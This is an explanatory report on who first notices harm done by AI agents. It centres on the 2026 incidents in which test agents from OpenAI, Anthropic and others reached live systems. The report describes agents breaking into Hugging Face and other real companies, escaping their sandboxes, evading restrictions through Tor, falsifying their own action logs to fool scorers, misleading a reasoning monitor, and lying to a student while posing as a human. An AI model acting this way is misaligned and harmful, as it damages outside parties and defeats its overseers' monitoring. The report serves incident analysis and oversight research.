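# External parties as the detection channel for harms caused by AI agents

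## Who is in a position to notice harm done by an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell (a text window for giving a computer commands). It can book a flight or edit a database itself, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until a person acts on it. The database may belong to someone who never agreed to deal with the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and counted a product as an agent only if it could choose its own tools, change things on a computer and make at least three tool calls by itself from a general instruction.

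When an agent harms someone outside the organisation running it, somebody has to notice the harm before anyone can stop it. That may be the company that trained the model, or a stranger whose website has slowed down. Whether they notice depends on how much of the agent's activity they can see, and nobody sees all of it.

### The parties

The developer trains the model behind the agent. The operator runs the agent by setting its task and supplying its tools and passwords, and can be anyone from a bank to a hobbyist. EU law calls the operator a deployer, except when a person uses an AI system privately (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026). An evaluator tests a model's abilities or behaviour, sometimes under contract to the developer. During a test, either the evaluator or the developer may be the operator.

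The affected party is a person or organisation outside the developer and operator that the agent harms or tries to harm. Other outsiders may also come across the agent: platforms it passes through, bystanders who see something odd, and authorities such as the police or a regulator. Earlier research that Allmendinger and colleagues review found that the people who suffer from AI incidents are often not the system's users. A "report a problem" button inside the product is not much use to them.

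| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Text going into and out of the model, and the account that sent it | What the agent's actions did to other people's systems |
| Operator | The task, the tool logs and the results that come back | Effects on strangers, unless one of them complains |
| Evaluator | Transcripts of its own test runs | Damage to real systems that the agent reaches by accident |
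| Platform | Accounts, uploads and traffic on its own service | The task behind them, and what the agent does elsewhere |
| Affected party | Requests, messages and damage on its own side | The model, the operator and the instructions |
| Bystander | A symptom, such as a page that will not load | Almost everything else |
| Authorities | Whatever others report, and what legal powers can obtain | Events that nobody reports |

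Authorities tend to learn of harm after others do. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, operators of high-risk systems must monitor them, keep logs, and report serious incidents first to the provider and then to the regulator.

### Two halves of the evidence

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) describes the problem in terms of five principals: a vendor, an operator, an agent, a victim, and an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, that acts for the victim. The vendor hosts the language model and is often its developer. But a company can also sell access to an open model that someone else trained, in which case that company has the logs.

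Each time the agent decides what to do next, it sends text to the vendor's model and gets text back. The vendor logs both, with the time, a session identifier and the customer's account. Software on the operator's machines then turns the reply into a click, a phone call or a database query, but the vendor does not observe that step. The vendor also may not have seen the original web page or email that the agent was reacting to, because the operator's software can rewrite incoming material before passing it on.

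The victim's server records show the requests, the network addresses they came from and perhaps some account names, but nothing that identifies the vendor, session or customer. If the victim complains about strange traffic on a Tuesday afternoon, even a willing vendor has no efficient way to find the session among all those running at the time. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap, and propose to bridge it by planting distinctive content for the agent to read and having the vendor search its logs for that content.

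Either side can notice that something is wrong, but linking what the two sides see is difficult. An attack may be obvious from the commands in the model's output, and a crashed server is obvious to its owner. Evidence of attacks by humans is split in the same way. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already link the evidence in a single case, using platform records and legal process, but they worry that agents will produce cases faster than people can work through them.

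Their model also assumes that the vendor keeps its logs for a time, which is not always true. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the internal records an investigator would want, including the prompts, the reasoning text that the model wrote before acting and the record of what each tool did. Much of this may not be kept for long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content. For customers with "zero data retention", it keeps no prompts or responses once it has processed a request. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, while the existing checks for these customers look at each interaction separately. It plans to address this with an automated system that compares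 related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow signal about the type of activity.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a monitoring scheme in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Monitoring data can be stored in the customer's own cloud account, and warnings go directly to the customer's staff without requiring review by Anthropic employees. This is better than deleting the data immediately, but it means that the first person in a position to notice harm may work for the organisation whose agent is causing it.

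How closely operators can watch their agents varies by product. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents they studied offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit, while 10 gave detailed traces of the agent's actions. They worked mainly from public documents, so some products may offer more monitoring than they found. They also report that neither the companies that sell agent-building software nor the businesses that build with it fully see what the other has contributed.

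An attentive operator can still miss harm by watching the wrong measure. *Who Owns This Agent?* includes a hypothetical case in which an agent told to reduce customer losses discovers that guilt-laden messages cut cancellations, and escalates to harassment. The operator sees the cancellation figures improve, but the person receiving the messages knows at once that something is wrong.

The operator cannot see some of an agent's effects. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that passes infectious code or instructions to a second agent belonging to someone else. The first agent's operator does not see what the second agent then does, and the second agent's operator has no particular reason to suspect an outside source. The paper also points out that no intermediary can monitor an agent that someone runs entirely on their own computer.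 Reports from those who deal with such an agent may be the only outside information about it, which is a strong argument for taking them seriously even if vendors' monitoring becomes very good.

### Five events that "detection" can mean

Detecting a harmful agent can mean several things. In a hypothetical case, a toy retailer has an agent check its rivals' prices every morning. One Saturday, a small shop's page loads without a price, and the agent, which has no instructions for a missing price, requests the page again several hundred times a minute.

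A customer who cannot pay emails the shop to say that the checkout is broken. This is first notice, the earliest moment at which anyone recognises the harmful activity, and it does not require knowing the cause. The shop's hosting company sees the flood of requests and blocks the addresses behind it, which is containment. On Monday a contractor reads the server logs and recognises that an AI agent is responsible, because the visitor had reworded its searches and tried ways around an error page, which a simple price-scraping program would not do. The contractor sends times and samples to the developer, whose staff match them to one customer account. This is attribution, the linking of the activity to the agent, account or organisation that produced it. The developer then alerts the operator, the toy retailer, which learns of the problem after almost everyone else. The last event is telling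 those affected, which the retailer does by writing to the shop to explain.

These parties do not always notice harm in the same order. If the toy retailer had read its own logs on Saturday, it would have known immediately whose agent it was, and might have stopped the agent before the shop's customer had finished typing. The retailer could also have stopped it completely, whereas the hosting company's block protects only one shop and not the next one on the agent's list.

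In 2026 several agents under test reached live systems, and in two of these cases outside parties removed or refused the agent's code. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one of the company's models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic learned of this only later, from its own transcripts. An affected party can stop harm without knowing who or what caused it. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a test in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and a human maintainer refused it.

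Many agents are hard to recognize because they look like people. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Only 7 published stable identifiers that a website could use to verify them, and 6 presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that the receiving site could confirm where they came from. Even a party that recognizes an agent may be unable to identify the model behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent had broken into the company's systems, but the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, did not yet know which model the agent used.

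An operator can easily neglect to tell the people affected, since by then its own problem may be over. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) observe that an operator can hold a complete technical record of what happened while the affected person has no notice, no reference number for the action and no way to get it corrected. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces and one clearly showed a way to contest an action. The imbalance is very large, but the sample was chosen for its technical detail and reflects only what people write about in public, so it cannot show how often real companies offer a remedy.

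An incident here is an event in which an AI system's use or malfunction causes harm, or an attempt at harm that somebody stops. The OECD, whose definitions many regulators borrow, counts only events that cause actual harm as incidents and calls events that could plausibly lead to harm hazards. The difference matters little for detection, because somebody has to notice a failed attempt too.

A flaw is a weakness that could lead to harm, whether or not it has. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. People who find flaws have usually looked for them and know which product they are testing, while the owner of an overloaded server sees the damage first, without having looked for a flaw or knowing which product is involved.

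### Agents in use and agents under test

Several of the best-documented cases of agents harming outsiders happened during tests. A cybersecurity test typically asks the model to break into a machine, which is supposed to be fictional, and retrieve hidden information. In Anthropic's three cases, a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were not. The models also lacked the misuse safeguards of the released versions, which Anthropic calls standard for such evaluations. UK AISI, the British government institute, counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one test. These figures don't measure how often ordinary agents attack people, since an agent such as a scheduling assistant isn't instructed to break into anything.

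Insiders can also see more in tests than in ordinary use. Anthropic had transcripts to search, and within a day of starting its review it had found all three incidents among 141,006 runs. Because the records were its own, it knew from the start whose model was responsible. An operator of an ordinary agent may have no comparable archive, and its developer may have kept nothing. Yet the earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion, so the evidence had gone unnoticed for about three months. If specialists with good records can miss harm for that long, it is hard to be confident that operators in everyday use would notice it.

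An organisation's server can receive the same requests from an AI agent whether the agent is being tested or deployed commercially. The test cases are therefore reasonable evidence about what outsiders can notice when an agent breaks into their systems, but much weaker evidence about what they notice in general, because victims can hardly miss much everyday harm, such as harassing messages or a crashed checkout.

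Lawmakers may treat harm that arises during testing differently from harm that arises outside it. Two members of the US Congress cited the Hugging Face intrusion when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Their bill would require developers to report certain severe events only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Under that wording, developers would not have to report the intrusion, because it came out of a test.

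## How did Hugging Face detect OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, locked the agents out by July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16, still not knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that they were its own. By then, its staff had seen agents misbehave in similar ways three times since May.

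The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which models try to turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its customer versions to measure the models' full capabilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, now a commercial product, also took part. OpenAI had meant to keep all the agents off the internet.

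### The warnings inside OpenAI

Most of the evidence about the early signs comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. On May 12 an agent left a note in the store asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found notes there and added their own, and the store became a message board. By May 26 agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. Around then an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access, but OpenAI describes no action that followed.

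On June 27 a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries one network connection after another to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On June 26 agents had also given themselves administrator powers over the store, but responders did not discover this until July.

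They discovered it because the agents overloaded the store, which went down late on July 4. After another alert on July 5, responders found the administrator accounts, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day OpenAI reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and shortly after midnight UTC on July 8 agents were on the internet again.

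OpenAI's alarms went off in June and July, and people looked into them, but they seem to have missed what the activity meant. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or why it mattered, when they dealt with the outage. They repaired a compromised piece of software and restarted the tests, as one might after an ordinary fault.

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. It also claims that its current monitoring, in which software examines the agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but a page alone would not have been enough, since the responders who received the June 27 alert let the run continue. Under a new rule that addresses this problem more directly, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot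 establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

There was at least one earlier sign, and an outsider found its full extent. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, describes evidence found in September by Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany. It indicated that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as May 13. Other researchers agreed that this looked like a search for a way in, but nobody found evidence that it succeeded or was connected to the July intrusion. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event. Its report does describe an agent using someone's exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers thought the probing went further. Nothing suggests that Hugging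 Face had noticed the probing either, so the affected party did not always have the advantage it had in July.

### The weekend of July 11

The agents got into Hugging Face by combining user credentials they found exposed online with weaknesses in how the company processed uploaded datasets. According to OpenAI's timeline, they first obtained confidential information from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. They were running their own commands that afternoon, and in under 13 hours they went from a single machine to administrator access across several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, according to Dubach's summary of the company's later timeline in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

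Hugging Face caught the intrusion with automated triage. Its systems constantly produce security records, and most of the anomalies in them are harmless. Software flags the anomalies, and a language model then separates the likely threats from the harmless ones. In this case, the system connected several signals that only together pointed to a compromise.

It is unclear exactly when Hugging Face detected the agents. Its announcement on Thursday, July 16, placed the detection "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, July 13. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday. Both could be right if the software raised a signal at the weekend and people acted on it on Monday. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal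 reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

One likely reason Hugging Face detected the agents first is that their behaviour stood out much more on its systems than on OpenAI's. A production server at Hugging Face should not be running an outsider's commands. At OpenAI, the agents were among tens of thousands that had been told to attack software, so staff expected to see attack commands. People familiar with OpenAI's testing also told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, and that these produce data too quickly for employees to follow all of it. OpenAI had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning, but used it mainly for internal coding work and not for research runs like these.

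### Safety filters blocked the forensic work

After finding the intrusion, Hugging Face had to establish what the agents had touched. It wanted AI models to read the log of more than 17,000 events, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

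Hugging Face turned instead to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The analysis took hours, when Hugging Face would normally expect it to take days. The company used the results to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity.

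The filters therefore did not delay first notice, and Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to them afterwards. A smaller company without the hardware or staff to run a large model might have known that it had been hacked but been unable to produce the details a developer would need to recognise its own agent. The attacking agents faced no such obstacle because OpenAI had removed the equivalent filters for the test. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme that gives defenders access to its models' cybersecurity abilities, but companies outside the programme would not have that help if they were attacked.

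### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face's July 16 announcement described an autonomous system that had taken many thousands of actions and appeared to be built on software for AI security research. The company could not tell whether the system used a jailbroken commercial model or one that anyone could download. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a leading AI lab, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

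OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this contact under July 16, based on a conference talk by OpenAI staff. The later technical report is probably more reliable on the date.

Two days after that enquiry, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and access rights on OpenAI's own systems, where agents were still running. Later that day the agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Hugging Face had shut the agents out of its systems six days earlier.

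This alert was about an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also says that on July 19 it saw no connection between the two. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that weekend, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out what they had done elsewhere.

The connection came from files the agents had stored in an outside account, which belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from that account, and on July 20 it asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Its investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same storage account. These matches showed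 that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face may therefore have had a strong clue before July 20. OpenAI doesn't specify when Hugging Face first found the hostname, or whether the name was recognisable as OpenAI's. If it was, the companies could perhaps have made the connection during their first exchange on July 17, and an established way to compare such details might have saved three days.

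The table dates the same five events as in the toy retailer's case, counting from the morning of July 11.

| Event | Date in July 2026 | Time since the intrusion began | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face first notices | 11–13 | 0–2 days | – |
| Hugging Face contains the intrusion | 13 | 2 days | 0–2 days |
| The companies attribute it to OpenAI's agents | 20 | 9 days | 7 days |
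| OpenAI learns of it as the operator | 20 | 9 days | Same day |
| OpenAI tells Hugging Face | 20 | 9 days | Same day |

Nearly all the delay came between containment and attribution. The last three events happened on the same day partly because OpenAI was both developer and operator, so it had no customer to track down and warn. OpenAI told the public on July 21, five days after Hugging Face did.

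### Who discovered it?

In its announcement that day, OpenAI (2026) wrote, "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." The sentence directly follows an account of how a model got into Hugging Face's servers, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had discovered that intrusion. The next paragraph, however, credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own infrastructure.

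According to the technical report, OpenAI's own tool detected agents attacking OpenAI's systems on July 19, and its staff found the Hugging Face credentials through their own investigation. But Hugging Face had already published its account of the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's answers to confirm that the two investigations concerned the same agents.

In July, Reuters had published an account less flattering to OpenAI, reproduced in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of July 16. Staff then found clues in internal logs over the weekend of July 18–19, though Reuters could not establish what had made them look. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to name any.

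OpenAI's later report confirms the main dates in that account and adds the missing reason, the July 19 alert. It gives less support to the idea that Hugging Face's post caused the discovery. According to OpenAI, the post prompted only the customer enquiry, although staff who already knew about the breach would presumably have paid more attention when Hugging Face credentials turned up. Fox Business's summary of the Reuters story appears to be wrong in saying that the two companies first communicated on July 20, because OpenAI had made its customer enquiry three days earlier.

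The evidence for these claims varies in quality. A dated public post shows that Hugging Face was first. The account of what happened inside OpenAI relies on OpenAI's own statements and anonymous sources. Forlini (2026) observes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report is almost entirely prose, whereas Hugging Face's technical account includes code and evidence from its systems.

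OpenAI had promised an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, and it appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly using AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation, so it cannot establish who discovered what. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

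OpenAI had described agents hunting for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions for the same purpose. In about 7% of the transcripts that the reviewers evaluated, agents succeeded in falsifying parts of the record, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. If agents get better at falsifying records, operators will be less able to rely on those records to catch them, and what the affected party sees will matter more.

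### The victims OpenAI found itself

OpenAI's logs helped identify affected outside parties besides Hugging Face. In an update on July 28, OpenAI said that during the incident its agents had used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. They used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage, and only read from the remaining two. Agents in other evaluations had entered a few more accounts. OpenAI said it was notifying the services directly.

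The technical report also describes how an agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and launched part of the attack on Hugging Face from there. Modal's own platform was not breached, but its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the customer's assets had been hacked.

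In cases like the two read-only accounts, the developer may be much better placed than the victim to detect the access. An agent that logs in with a valid password and changes nothing looks like the account's owner. The owner sees no broken page or crashed server, and may learn of the access only if someone at the developer checks the logs and tells them.

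## Who noticed first in the other test incidents of 2026?

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It found intrusions that neither it nor the victims it could reach had noticed at the time. By the end of September, the UK's AI Security Institute, Meta and Google had also disclosed that agents under test had targeted real people or systems, and OpenAI had disclosed another case.

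### Anthropic searches its transcripts

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search, which found three break-ins among 141,006 runs. On Monday, July 27, it notified the three organisations concerned and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. The public learned of the break-ins on July 30.

At first Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. In the same announcement, the company also writes that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", which implies all three. This was probably true of the third as well, but Anthropic had not yet spoken to anyone there.

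The break-ins were not especially subtle. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, so it found a real company with the same name online and attacked that instead. It took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in a later assessment that the model deleted records. In another case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's web application by reading passwords off an exposed page meant for programmers and by entering database commands into the application's inputs. Both methods are old, and a company still open to them may not have much monitoring either, which could be why these victims noticed less than Hugging Face did.

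The research model eventually identified its target as real and stopped. Stopping limited the damage but alerted nobody, and Anthropic learned of the attack only from the transcript. The stop may also have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

In its first search, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, the outside organisation that was to review the incidents. They contained a fourth intrusion, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic found this intrusion about seven months after it happened, and might have taken longer if it had not been preparing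 for an outside review.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe.

The search is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's own tests and training included no fifth incident of this kind. It could have missed milder cases, and it did not cover what customers' agents had done.

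The runs behind these four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which gave plenty of time to step in, but nobody was watching live. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online, so neither had a particular reason to look for real victims.

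### The package that PyPI removed

In one of the three July cases, an outside party, the Python package registry PyPI, caught a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had published, and its security software removed the package after about an hour. The model had found a document in its fictional environment telling new employees to install a package that did not exist. It published its own under that name, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. The PyPI team did not know that an AI model had made the package until Anthropic told them after the July review.

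PyPI's software caught the package but not the intrusion that followed. One of the 15 real systems that ran the code was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The code sent the scanner's credentials to Mythos 5, and the model used them to get into the company's database. Removing the package could not undo that intrusion, which Anthropic seems to have been the first to notice, through its search.

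Anthropic tested its newer monitoring tools on the old transcripts to see whether they would have caught the behaviour sooner. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught it reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model insisted in its reasoning that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. One of the model's arguments was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which it considered proof that the environment was staged. PyPI's software had no access to this reasoning and assessed only the package.

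The UK institute found the same weakness when it studied its own incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the model in a simulation from a summary of its work, just before it submitted the code. They added statements to the summary saying that the person in charge of the project was real and had nothing to do with the test. With 16 of these statements added, the model still attacked in every trial. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

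Yet when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person. A monitor that reads only what the model writes while working can therefore miss what a direct question would reveal. The outsiders in the UK case didn't see the model's reasoning, so it couldn't mislead them, although the agent tried to mislead them in other ways.

### The student and the network alert

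The UK institute ran its test between July 25 and 28 and deliberately left the agents' internet access on. According to Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, the worst run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found a project unrelated to the test on GitHub, a site where programmers share and jointly edit code. The agent submitted a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) that hid malware behind a genuine bug fix.

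Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the malware by chance. More than 20 internships had turned him down over the summer, and he was looking for projects to contribute to so that his GitHub page would look better (Reuters, 2026). He publicly warned that the request contained malware. The agent denied it and, posing as a German engineer on a second account, claimed to have checked the code and found it clean.

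Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, which briefly let the agent execute commands there, and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion. Claude confirmed his suspicion; the agent was also a copy of Claude. The project's maintainer then rejected the request.

Demir assumed he was arguing with a person, he told Reuters, "because it was clearly lying to me". He learned it was software only when the institute contacted him. Without the institute's investigation, the incident would have looked like the work of another human hacker on GitHub.

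On the morning of July 28, the institute's own security software flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent had been using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The team found the malicious pull request soon afterwards and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The use of Tor triggered the alert, not anything the agent was doing to people on GitHub, so an agent that didn't need Tor might have carried on for longer.

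It is unclear whether Demir's warning or the alert came first. UK AISI's post does not give a time for the warning. According to Willison (2026), the timeline in UK AISI's technical report marks when a user called PERSON_C warned publicly but does not mark the alert. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies PERSON_C as Demir.

Demir very probably noticed first. The agent answered him, so it was still running when he posted his warning. If its run ended before the morning of July 28, the warning came before the alert. If the institute cut the run short, the alert came at most an hour before the end. The alert could then have come before the warning only if the whole argument fit into that hour: the first denial, the second account's support, the agent's edits to its earlier posts, and a new story in which the malicious code was an accidental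 leftover from private testing. This is possible, since an agent can type quickly, but unlikely.

UK AISI writes that "we identified this behaviour through our own procedures". That is how the institute found out, and in the same post it credits the people on GitHub who caught the code. But their warning never reached the institute. Demir sensibly posted it on the project's page, where nothing pointed to a British government laboratory.

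In a different run of the same test, Mythos 5 planted malicious package files that ran in at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping software components up to date. GitHub suspended the agent's account, and the agent appealed while pretending to be human. The agent must still have been running when it appealed, so this suspension also came before the institute stopped the test.

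The institute told GitHub about the agents before publishing its account on August 4, and worked with the company to notify the users the agents had approached. It was slower to tell OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute informed it only on August 3, six days after stopping the runs.

### Irregular's other clients, and Google

OpenAI's post of August 4 disclosed a second incident. On July 29, Irregular had told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during a test. The website happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and the test machines were online by mistake. The incident closely resembles the Opus 4.7 case at Anthropic. The two companies may be describing the same exercise, though neither says so.

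Anthropic had told Irregular about its own findings only two days earlier, so Irregular probably then checked its work for other clients. If so, the discovery goes back to Hugging Face, which caught OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic's search, Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Irregular alerted OpenAI, all less than two weeks after Hugging Face's public announcement. By noticing an attack on itself, Hugging Face seems to have helped reveal attacks that other companies had not noticed.

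Meta's case is probably part of the same chain. On August 5 the company disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes from press coverage, a spokesperson blamed a mistake by Irregular that had left the model online. It is unclear from the statement who noticed the intrusion or when the victim found out. According to OpenAI, Irregular had also been in touch about related incidents at other labs, so it may well have told Meta. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, questioned whether Meta's real-time detection of unusual behaviour was adequate, a reasonable question for every company in this section.

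In September, Google said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems, according to an NBC News report that Järviniemi and colleagues cite. This was more than a month after Anthropic publicly urged other labs to search their records. The date of the announcement alone does not show how long Google took to notice the intrusion, investigate it or decide to disclose it. It also does not show whether Google or one of the three victims noticed first.

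### Counting the incidents

The table puts these cases beside the Hugging Face intrusion. A dash marks a point that the statements described above leave open.

| Incident | First to notice the activity | First to identify the agent | When affected parties learned its source | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's evidence | July 20 | July 16 (attack), July 21 (source) |
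| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Anthropic | Anthropic | By September | September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Anthropic | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Claude Mythos 5 on PyPI | PyPI | Anthropic | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Anthropic's research model | Anthropic | Anthropic | From July 27 | July 30 |
| UK AISI's test | The student, very probably | UK AISI | By August 4 | August 4 |
| OpenAI's model in Irregular's test | Irregular, apparently | Irregular, apparently | By August 4 | August 4 |
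| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | – | – | – | August 5 |
| Google's three intrusions | – | – | – | September |

Seven incidents remain when Meta and Google are excluded. Outsiders were the first to notice harmful activity in three of them (Hugging Face, PyPI and the student Demir), and insiders were first in the other four. Insiders were the first to work out which agent was responsible in all seven, though OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help. Hugging Face recognised by itself that it was dealing with some kind of AI agent, but PyPI's software and Demir did not.

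Adding Meta's case and Google's three would make eleven incidents, and outsiders could have noticed first in three to seven of them.

Outsiders and insiders differed more clearly in speed than in how many incidents they noticed first. PyPI's software took about an hour, Demir posted the warning while the agent was still at work, and Hugging Face needed two days at most. Anthropic took around seven months in the January case and up to three months in the others. Outsiders mostly caught the activity quickly or not at all, while insiders could still search their records much later.

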